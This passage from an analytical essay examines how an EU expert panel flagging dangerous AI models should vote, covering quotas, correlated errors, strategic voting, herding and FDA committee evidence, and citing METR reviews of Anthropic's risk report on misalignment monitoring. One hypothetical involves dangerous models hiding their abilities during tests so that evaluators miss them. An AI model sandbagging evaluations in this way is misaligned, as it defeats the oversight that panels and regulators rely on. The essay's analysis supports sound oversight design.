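If the Commission set the quota at three because it expected reluctant members, but they turned out to be alarmed, the panel would flag 70% of safe models. If the panel's mood changed unpredictably from one model to the next, perhaps with the news, no fixed quota could correct for it. In Li and Hai's formula, such a shift has the same effect as a shared blind spot.

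Under a simple majority, a panel with both kinds of member does almost as well as one whose members all have moderate views, because the two groups' leanings roughly cancel out (bottom row of the table).

AI experts seem to fall into groups like these. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found two clusters: those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an agent people may be unable to control. Field also found that the least worried respondents tended to be the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. The survey didn't ask anyone to judge particular models, so we can't tell from it how differently the two groups would vote. But if they differ as much as the reluctant and alarmed members in the table, the choice of panelists affects the panel's error rates as much as the choice of quota. Replacing the four alarmed members with reluctant ones would raise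 the miss rate from 14% to 48% under the same voting rule.

### When a unanimous vote is a warning sign

A unanimous vote is the strongest possible evidence when panelists' errors are independent, but when they share errors it can be weaker evidence than a vote with one dissenter.

Suppose the nine members judge models independently, as in the original example, except that 2% of safe models come with something that misleads all nine into flagging them, such as a faulty test they all trust. If 5% of models are dangerous, a model with eight votes to flag has a 99.8% chance of being dangerous, while a model with nine has only about a 10% chance. Nine members judging independently would seldom all flag even a dangerous model, so the most likely explanation for a unanimous vote is a shared error.

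Li and Hai proved that if panelists' errors are equally correlated on safe and dangerous models, every additional vote to flag raises the probability that the model is dangerous. Nine votes can be weaker evidence than eight only if errors are more correlated on safe models than on dangerous ones. Even then, they aren't always weaker. Li and Hai tried 162 combinations of error rates and correlations, and additional votes sometimes weakened the evidence of danger in 38 of them.

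For AI models, the opposite pattern seems more worrying. Suppose that 5% of dangerous models hide their abilities during tests, so nobody flags them, and that members make independent errors about all the others. A model that no member flags then has a 1.9% chance of being dangerous, while one that exactly one member flags has less than a 0.01% chance. The single flag means the model isn't one of those that fool everybody, and the other eight members would probably have caught an ordinary dangerous model.

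This example is oversimplified because a real panelist who votes alone to flag may have found what the model was hiding, so it doesn't justify ignoring her. But it shows that 60 votes against an alert can mean very little if all 60 members relied on tests that the model could recognise.

Agreement is still evidence that a panel is right, but it doesn't make the answer nearly certain. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer for 319 pairs of sentences and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the pairs that split them. They were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs they agreed on, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on roughly 0.02%.

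An official who receives an alert backed by 60 votes should therefore ask what the members based their votes on. The vote is very strong evidence if half of them ran their own tests. If they all relied on the same memo, she should check that memo, because an error in it could have affected every vote.

### Who sees the company's data

There will probably be only one memo, because the EU panel's confidentiality rules allow only the rapporteur and two contributors to see a provider's documents. Article 17 of the European Commission's regulation also limits how long they have access. The rapporteur must first declare that she will use the material only for the stated purpose and describe how she will protect it. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk. Article 13 forbids members from revealing confidential information.

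The other 57 members must either rely on what those three can tell them or vote on public evidence. If they rely on the rapporteur, they add almost nothing to her judgment. Suppose she would flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and everybody follows her. The panel has exactly her error rates, whatever the quota. If the 57 instead vote on public evidence that makes a dangerous model look safe, about 11 of them will vote to flag it. The three who have seen the documents bring the total to about 14 votes, too few even for a one-third quota.

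One argument for giving the documents to only a few people is that they can study them properly. In a simple model by Arrhenius and Markström, an expert starts with a 50% chance of being right and improves steadily as she studies. If she gains ten percentage points a day, she reaches 80% after three days. Three experts with one day each would reach 60%, and their majority would be right 65% of the time. The group does better than the single expert only if working together makes each member learn more than twice as fast. This supports a small panel that reads everything, but the EU has a large panel in which most members vote without having read the documents.

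An outside review of Anthropic's risk report shows that information missing from a public version can change reviewers' judgments. In August 2026 the company published a redacted version, concluding that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those with goals their developers did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that conclusion from the internal version. They work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, though mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

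Anyone who read only the public version would probably have overrated the monitoring. Sixty such readers would have made the same mistake, and their votes would have looked like agreement among experts. The hidden examples changed the reviewers' opinion of one safeguard but not their overall verdict, so secrecy would not have stopped a justified alert here. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted it or vetoed its publication, but did neither.

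A second disagreement, over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, was closer to the kind of threshold a panel has to vote on. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the increase as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

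METR staff also had access to other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If panelists needed only a reason to suspect that a model had crossed such a threshold, those who read the private version could easily have voted for an alert when those who read the public version would not.

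Full access didn't settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to read it. Independent votes are most useful for evidence like this, because different readers will make different mistakes. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so few outsiders could read it. The EU panel, with three readers, would face the same problem.

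The panel could learn more from those three if each wrote a separate assessment before they compared notes. If each would miss 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, with independent errors, and the other members followed the majority view of the three, both error rates would fall from 10% to about 3%. Separate assessments would also give the other 57 members three opinions to weigh instead of one, without requiring more people to see the company's secrets. They wouldn't help if the documents themselves were misleading.

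## Whether panelists vote on their own evidence

The calculations so far assume that each panelist votes on her own evidence about a model. But even a panelist who only wants the right answer may have reason to vote *strategically*, basing her vote on what would have to be true for it to decide the outcome. She may also have reason to *herd*, which means hearing her colleagues' votes first and going along with them.

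### When one vote decides

A panelist's vote changes the result only when the other votes fall exactly one short of the threshold. A strategic panelist therefore considers only that case when judging how likely the model is to be dangerous.

Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, missing a dangerous model is as bad as flagging a safe one, and a nine-member panel needs five votes to flag a model. One member's evidence points to danger. Her vote changes the outcome only if exactly four of her eight colleagues vote to flag. If they all vote on their own evidence, five members then have evidence of danger and four have evidence of safety, and the model has only a 35% chance of being dangerous. She should therefore vote against flagging it, even though her own evidence points to danger.

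With a quota of six, her vote matters only if exactly five colleagues vote to flag. Hers is then the sixth signal of danger, which puts the chance of danger at 84%, so she should vote to flag. A colleague in the same position whose evidence points to safety would have five signals of danger against four of safety. The chance of danger would then be 35%, so she should vote against flagging. Each panelist can therefore vote on her own evidence. Six is also the least harmful quota at this base rate if missing a dangerous model is as bad as flagging a safe one.

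Austen-Smith and Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that people who all want the same thing can still have reason not to vote on their own evidence. If they are equally able, that reason disappears only when the voting threshold is the one that would work best if everyone did vote on their own evidence.

This was a problem for Condorcet's theorem because most proofs of it assume honest votes. Austen-Smith and Banks concluded that nobody had yet explained why a majority of rational people should always do better than one person. Andrew McLennan gave a partial answer in 1998. Because the members share a goal, no member gains by abandoning the way of voting that serves the group best. Strategic members can therefore be at least as accurate as honest ones under the same quota, if they all settle on that way of voting.

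### Twelve members who must all agree

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this reasoning to juries in a 1998 paper, "Convicting the Innocent". Feddersen explained in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* that if jurors voted naively under a unanimity rule, guilty people would almost always go free. Strategic jurors convict more of the guilty, but also more of the innocent.

Suppose a panel of 12 sends an alert only if every member votes for it. Half of the models are dangerous, and each member's evidence is right 80% of the time for both dangerous and safe models. Every member wants an alert only if the chance of danger is above 90%. If all 12 voted on their own evidence, they would flag 7% of dangerous models (0.8^12) and miss the other 93%. They would flag a safe model about four times in a billion (0.2^12).

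If a member's evidence points to safety, her vote matters only if all 11 colleagues vote to flag. If they are voting on their own evidence, they have 11 signals of danger and she has one of safety. Her signal cancels one of theirs, leaving 10. Each signal shifts the odds by a factor of four, so the odds of danger are 4^10, or about a million to one, and she should vote to flag.

But if every member in her position did the same, the panel would flag every model, and her colleagues' votes would tell her nothing. She would then have no reason to ignore her own evidence. The stable outcome, or equilibrium, is in between. Members whose evidence points to danger always vote to flag, and members whose evidence points to safety do so with some probability *s*. Each member then votes to flag a dangerous model with probability *t* and a safe one with probability *f*, where:

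*t* = 0.8 + 0.2*s* and *f* = 0.2 + 0.8*s*

A member will leave her vote to chance only if both choices are equally good. So when her vote decides, the chance of danger must be exactly 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Her 11 colleagues' votes multiply the odds by (*t*/*f*)^11, and her own evidence divides them by four:

(*t*/*f*)^11 × 1/4 = 9

This makes *t*/*f* the eleventh root of 36, or 1.385. Solving for *s* gives 0.576, so more than half of the members whose evidence points to safety vote to flag anyway. Then *t* is 0.915 and *f* is 0.661. All 12 members flag a dangerous model with probability 0.915^12, or about 35%, so the panel misses about 65% of dangerous models. All 12 flag a safe model with probability 0.661^12, or about 0.7%.

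With a quota of seven, members would have no reason to vote strategically. Seven signals of danger against five make the odds 16 to 1 that the model is dangerous, which is enough for an alert, but a six-six split makes the odds even, which is too low. The panel would miss 1.9% of dangerous models and flag 0.4% of safe ones. Unanimity is worse on both counts, even with a larger panel. Sixty strategic members who had to vote unanimously would miss 69% of dangerous models and flag 0.8% of safe ones.

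Requiring 90% certainty is far stricter than "reason to suspect", so the table also includes members who want an alert whenever the chance of danger is above 30%. The table lists misses first and false alarms second.

| Votes needed | All vote on their own evidence | Strategic members who want 90% certainty | Strategic members who want 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 0.006% / 20.5% | 21% / 2.8% | 1.0% / 10% |
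| 7 of 12 | 1.9% / 0.4% | 1.9% / 0.4% | 1.6% / 0.9% |
| 12 of 12 | 93% / 0.0000004% | 65% / 0.7% | 17% / 46% |

Strategic members partly undo a quota they think is wrong. Under unanimity they vote to flag models that look safe to them, and with a quota of four they hold back from flagging models that look dangerous. By their own standards, this reduces the total harm from a badly chosen quota. But lowering the quota to catch more dangerous models may catch fewer than expected. An advantage of the simple majority is that its error rates hardly depend on whether members are strategic.

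### Straw polls and open discussion

The 12 members in this example never talk to each other. Peter Coughlan responded to Feddersen and Pesendorfer by letting members talk before they vote. Suppose they first hold a straw poll, which is not binding, and all report their evidence honestly. If seven or more report danger, the odds that the model is dangerous are at least 16 to 1, and all 12 now want an alert, including those whose own evidence pointed to safety. The official vote is then unanimous. The panel misses 1.9% of dangerous models and flags 0.4% of safe ones whether the quota is one, seven or twelve.

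Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) also considers mistrials. If a jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, one juror's vote can matter whether the other 11 want to acquit or convict. Under some conditions honest voting is then rational, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. This part of the defence doesn't carry over to alerts, because a panel that fails to agree sends none, just as if it had voted against sending one.

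The straw poll works only if members want an alert at about the same level of risk. Suppose 11 members want to be 90% sure of danger before sending an alert, while the twelfth wants to be only 30% sure and has evidence that points to safety. His answer in the poll matters only if exactly six colleagues report danger. The true count is then six against six, which means a 50% chance of danger. That is above his 30% threshold, so he reports danger too, and his colleagues send an alert they would not have wanted had they known his evidence. Once they suspect him of this, they will discount what he says even when he is honest.

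Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv proved in 2007 that if members can talk freely before voting, every quota except the two extremes (one vote and unanimity) makes the same set of outcomes possible. Suppose the members agree during the discussion on what to do and then all vote that way. With a quota of 20, 31 or 40 out of 60, one member who votes differently doesn't change the outcome, so nobody gains by doing it. The proof shows only which outcomes are possible. Members still have to agree on one, and the quota may affect which one they choose.

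If an alert requires a unanimous vote, any member can block it. David Austen-Smith and Feddersen showed in 2006 that this discourages candour. A member can safely exaggerate the danger during the discussion, because she can still vote no if her colleagues' evidence turns out to be reassuring. Under majority rule this is riskier, because her colleagues might believe her and outvote her. Austen-Smith and Feddersen found that unanimity allows everyone to be fully honest only if all members are known to want the same thing in every case, while a majority rule can allow it even when members are unsure of each other's preferences.

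That assumption would describe the EU panel poorly, because its members probably differ in how much evidence they want before issuing an alert. The panel's quota of 31 is well short of unanimity. But a silence procedure in which one objection blocked an alert would give every member a veto and therefore a reason to be less frank.

### Laboratory tests

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory on students in 2000. Groups of three or six guessed which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each student privately drew a ball whose colour matched the jar 70% of the time, and then the group voted. One answer stood for a guilty verdict and needed either a majority or a unanimous vote. In some rounds the students held a straw poll first.

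If students were perfectly strategic, those whose ball pointed to "innocent" should have voted "guilty" 31% of the time in groups of three under unanimity, and 65% of the time in groups of six. More than a third voted "guilty" in the small groups, and nearly half did in the larger ones. Many people therefore do vote strategically, though less precisely than the theory predicts. In the straw polls, most students reported their ball honestly.

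The theory did worse at predicting group decisions. It implies that groups of six would convict the innocent 19% of the time under unanimity, more often than under majority rule, but the students convicted the innocent less often under unanimity. People vote inconsistently, and under unanimity one stray vote can block a conviction. A panel designer should therefore expect unanimity to cause many misses, but has less reason to fear extra false alarms.

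Jacob Goeree and Yariv ran a larger test in 2011, using groups of nine and the same kind of jars. They compared a simple majority, two thirds and unanimity, with and without free discussion by computer chat. The theory predicts that nine strategic people whose evidence is right 70% of the time will have miss and false alarm rates of 9.9% each under a simple majority. Under unanimity without discussion, the predicted rates are 48% for misses and 20% for false alarms. If everyone shared their evidence honestly, both rates would fall to 9.9% under unanimity too.

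The students' behaviour followed this pattern. Without chat, the voting rules led to clearly different decisions, in the direction the theory predicts. With chat, the differences shrank and the groups became more accurate under every rule. This happened even when Goeree and Yariv paid some students to prefer one answer. Most students still told the truth about their evidence.

*Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* reports an experiment in which subjects knew that their preferences differed. The great majority consistently told the truth, while the most sophisticated consistently lied. The scientists on an AI panel may be more sophisticated than the average student, but they also have reputations to protect and will meet again, which makes lying riskier.

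Participants in the jar experiments usually know exactly how reliable their evidence is, but no panelist knows that about her evidence on an AI model. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, withheld this information and found that people still voted strategically. The difference in how easily people can share their evidence is harder to address. Anyone can report the colour of a ball in a word, but a panelist may need an hour to explain why a test result worries her, and confidentiality rules may forbid her to explain it at all.

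When a panelist can explain her evidence, discussion may help more than lowering the quota. In the earlier example, a nine-member panel with three biologists missed the dangerous virus model 72% of the time with a quota of five and 8% with a quota of three. If the biologists instead shared their findings and the other six members followed the majority of the three, the panel would miss it 2.8% of the time. It would flag 10% of safe models, compared with 26% under the quota of three. The six would have to recognise which colleagues to trust, which is easier when the danger is a virus than when it belongs to no established field.

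### Hearing the other votes first

Panelists who vote one after another can also learn what their colleagues think from the earlier votes. In theory, this should make little difference to strategic voters. Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione proved in 2000 that the equilibria of a simultaneous vote are also equilibria when people vote in sequence. A strategic voter assumes that her vote is decisive, so she learns little from the earlier votes that she hadn't already taken into account.

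*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared simultaneous and sequential voting under both unanimity and majority rule, and found that people behaved significantly differently when they voted in sequence than when they voted simultaneously.

When members vote in turn, herding can make the whole panel's decision depend on one member's evidence. Suppose half of the models are dangerous, and each of the nine members votes for whichever answer she thinks more likely after combining her own evidence with what she can infer from the earlier votes. The first member votes to flag, which makes the odds of danger 3.5 to 1. The second member's evidence points to safety, which lowers the odds by a factor of 0.375 to about 1.3 to 1, so she votes to flag too. Because she would have flagged the model either way, the third member learns nothing from her vote and is in the same position as she was. The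 same is true of every later member, so all nine vote to flag whatever their own evidence shows.

The table compares this with a simultaneous vote, again with misses first.

| Votes needed | Members vote at the same time | Members vote in turn and follow earlier votes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 2.5% / 8.6% | 11% / 24% |
| 5 of 9 | 9.9% / 2.0% | 11% / 24% |
| 6 of 9 | 27.0% / 0.3% | 12% / 24% |
| 9 of 9 | 96.0% / 0.00005% | 30% / 20% |

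With a quota of five, voting in turn multiplies false alarms by twelve. A higher quota doesn't help, because the mistaken votes are mostly unanimous. If all nine must agree, the panel has exactly the same error rates as whoever votes first. The example is extreme because every member abandons her own evidence as soon as the odds favour the other answer.

### Herding among drug experts

The best evidence on real experts comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs and medical devices. On difficult cases, it seeks nonbinding advice from a committee of outside experts, who discuss the data in public, usually for a day, and then vote.

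Until August 2007, FDA panel members voted aloud, one after another, and gave their reasons as they voted. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the chair asked a Dr Katona to start, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." The FDA then switched to simultaneous votes so that early voters could no longer influence later ones. Members now press a button, then say how they voted and why after the vote has closed.

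Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, studied 10,466 votes by panel members on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Members were unanimous on 48% of questions when they voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously. This alone doesn't prove that they herded, because the simultaneous votes came later and those questions may have been harder. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model that uses the order of the votes. In the model, some members rely only on their own evidence and others also weigh the votes they have heard. The simultaneous votes show how members vote without hearing the others.

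They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, which would have gone the other way if the member had voted on her own evidence. In their simulations, when the right answer was equally likely to be yes or no, this herding raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%. An official who took unanimity as a sign of strong evidence would often have misjudged how strong the evidence was.

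Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to be influenced by earlier votes (55% against 38%), and patient representatives were the least likely. The EU panel's members serve two-year terms, so they should gain some of the regular members' confidence, but a biologist may still feel like a temporary member when voting on a question about computer hacking. Newham and Midjord also calculated that voting in turn does the most harm when members' evidence is weak and when they fail to realise that earlier voters may have been herding too. Evidence about AI models is probably less reliable than a drug expert's evidence, which they estimated points the wrong way about 20% of the time.

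### Better discussions, or fewer followers

A later study suggests that the new voting method also changed the discussion before the vote. Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, analysed the transcripts of 563 FDA committee meetings from 1999 to 2016. After the switch, discussions ranged more widely, as measured by how much the words in them differed in meaning. Members also shared the speaking time more equally and directed more of their questions to each other.

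Chan and Markou argue that a member who will hear other people's votes and reasons before voting can stay quiet during the discussion, while one who votes at the same time as everyone else needs to find out beforehand what the others know. They attribute just over half of the fall in unanimous votes to the broader discussions. Once they controlled for the breadth of discussion, they could no longer detect a separate effect of the voting method. These findings are less certain than the fall itself, because nobody assigned meetings to have broad or narrow discussions.

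They also looked at how the approved drugs turned out.

| | Votes in turn | Simultaneous votes |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs the committees recommended | 67% | 72% |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later received one | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |

A boxed warning is the FDA's most serious safety notice. The committees recommended slightly more drugs than before, so greater strictness does not explain these results. But there were too few withdrawals to support a firm conclusion, and older drugs have had more time for problems to appear. When Chan and Markou accounted for time on the market, the fall in new boxed warnings was still statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals was not.

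Every committee switched on the same day, so there is no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in those years, which could explain part of the improvement. However, the results held after controlling for members' conflicts. The study cannot show whether the committees wrongly rejected fewer good drugs, because rejected drugs rarely reach the market. An AI panel would have a similar difficulty with the models it didn't flag.

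Simultaneous voting may not remove every effect of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of the FDA's heart-device panel with split votes between 1997 and 2005. Members seated so that they spoke later were more often in the minority, in simultaneous votes as well as sequential ones. If members were simply herding, late voters would tend to join the majority instead. Perhaps early speakers persuade the undecided members, and by the time the late ones speak, the others have already decided. The result comes from one panel, and the evidence for simultaneous votes was barely statistically significant. Drawing lots for the speaking order would be an easy precaution.

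### How much the discussion is worth

Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, used FDA committee meetings from 2007 to 2020 to model how members' opinions shifted as company and FDA experts answered their questions. In their simulations, halving the discussion or removing it generally made the committees' recommendations much less accurate.

They also estimated how many members must be ready to vote before a discussion ends. The committees behaved as if this quota were very high, most commonly unanimity, so one unsatisfied member could keep the questions going. Lowering the quota to two thirds or a simple majority helped some committees and hurt others. A panel could keep a simple majority for sending an alert but let a small minority insist on more discussion first. This would give doubters much of the protection of a unanimity rule without giving them a veto.

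By these estimates, seven of the 15 committees would give the right recommendation more than 80% of the time, and four would do so less than half the time. The weak committees had information as good as the others', but their members differed in how they weighed the two errors. As a result, these committees were very good at approving good products and poor at rejecting bad ones, or the reverse. The model behind these estimates assumes that members learn only from the answers that everyone hears, so it can't show whether they would vote on private evidence or keep it to themselves.

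The FDA usually does what its committees advise. Canen and Iaryczower report that it follows the advice fully 84% of the time and partly another 10%. Chan and Markou found that it agreed with 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority ones. Unanimous cases are probably clearer, which would explain some of the difference. But herding distorts the votes, and if officials give extra weight to unanimity, it also makes the result look more certain to them.

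Officials sometimes overrule even a lopsided vote. In November 2020 no member of an FDA committee voted to accept the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, as primary evidence that it worked, but the FDA approved the drug the following year. Three advisers resigned in protest, and the manufacturer had pulled the drug by the start of 2024, according to Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*. If the AI Office overruled the panel's alerts in the same way, improving how the panel votes would achieve little.

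### Members who worry about their own record

A member may also vote against her evidence to protect her reputation. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* analyses experts who want the committee to reach the right answer and also want to have voted for the right answer themselves. On a large panel, the second motive can outweigh the first because one vote rarely decides the outcome.

On the nine-member panel with a quota of five, a member's vote decides the outcome for about 14% of dangerous models. On a panel of 60 members with the same ability, independent errors and a quota of 31, it decides the outcome for about one dangerous model in 1,100. A member's vote on the larger panel has almost no effect on public safety, but it still goes on her record. If people blame her more for supporting a false alarm than for failing to support a justified one, she has a reason to vote no on all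 but the most obvious cases. That pattern of blame seems likelier than the reverse, since false alarms are easier to notice than misses.

A secret ballot would remove most of this pressure, and the secretariat could still keep the private record suggested earlier. FDA members vote simultaneously and then announce their votes in public, so the agency's experience shows that experts can vote more independently without secrecy, but not how they would vote in a secret ballot.

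### Procedures that could matter more than the quota

The EU panel could adopt several of these procedures without changing the 31-vote rule. The simplest is to have everyone vote at the same time. If the secretariat emails a draft alert to 60 people and they reply to all, the panel is in effect voting in turn, because later voters can count the earlier replies. Members could instead reply only to the secretariat, which would publish the totals after the deadline, at no cost. In the herding example, voting simultaneously lowers the false alarm rate by 22 percentage points, whereas raising the quota from five to six in a simultaneous vote lowers it by less than two points and raises the miss rate by 17.

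Simultaneous votes don't protect members from herding during the discussion. To guard against that, each member could write down her assessment before she hears anyone else's, as the Norwegian radiologists do before they discuss a mammogram. The secretariat could then show the panel the spread of opinion without names, as a straw poll. If 25 members privately doubt a model, each would learn that she isn't alone. The laboratory results suggest that most people would answer honestly, but no study described here tests private first assessments on a real panel that later votes. Private assessments also can't correct an error in a test report that everyone has read.

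Written reasons have the weakest evidence behind them. FDA members explained their votes both before and after 2007, so giving reasons can't by itself account for the agency's improvement. The timing may have contributed, because members now explain their votes after voting has closed. Written reasons would still help the AI Office see how many members relied on the same memo. But members may vote for whatever is easiest to defend in writing, and for a scientist that is often the position that the evidence is inconclusive.

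Members who know nothing about a hazard need a way to abstain without affecting the result. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in another paper, from 1996, that an uninformed voter who shares the others' goals often does best to abstain, because her vote matters only when it overturns the choice of people who know more. Under the EU panel's quota, however, an abstention counts against the alert. Suppose only the three members who have seen a company's documents know anything about the hazard. If the other 57 abstain, no alert can pass. If 29 of them instead voted for the alert and 28 against, the majority of the three would decide, which is the best use of what the panel knows. No panel could seriously organise such a vote, but the separate assessments proposed in the previous section would give the same result.

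How much these procedures help depends on what is wrong with the panel. An honest straw poll helps the 12-member panel a great deal when the vote must be unanimous, but not at all when seven votes are enough. Simultaneous voting helps a lot only if members would otherwise follow each other. Nobody has measured how much people who assess AI models vote strategically or follow each other.

The AI Office could use the test files proposed earlier to find out whether panelists vote on their own evidence. Organisers could randomly assign some groups of members to vote in turn and others to vote simultaneously, and let half the groups of each kind discuss the file first. They could also count how many members changed their votes after hearing the others, and check whether those members moved towards the right answer.
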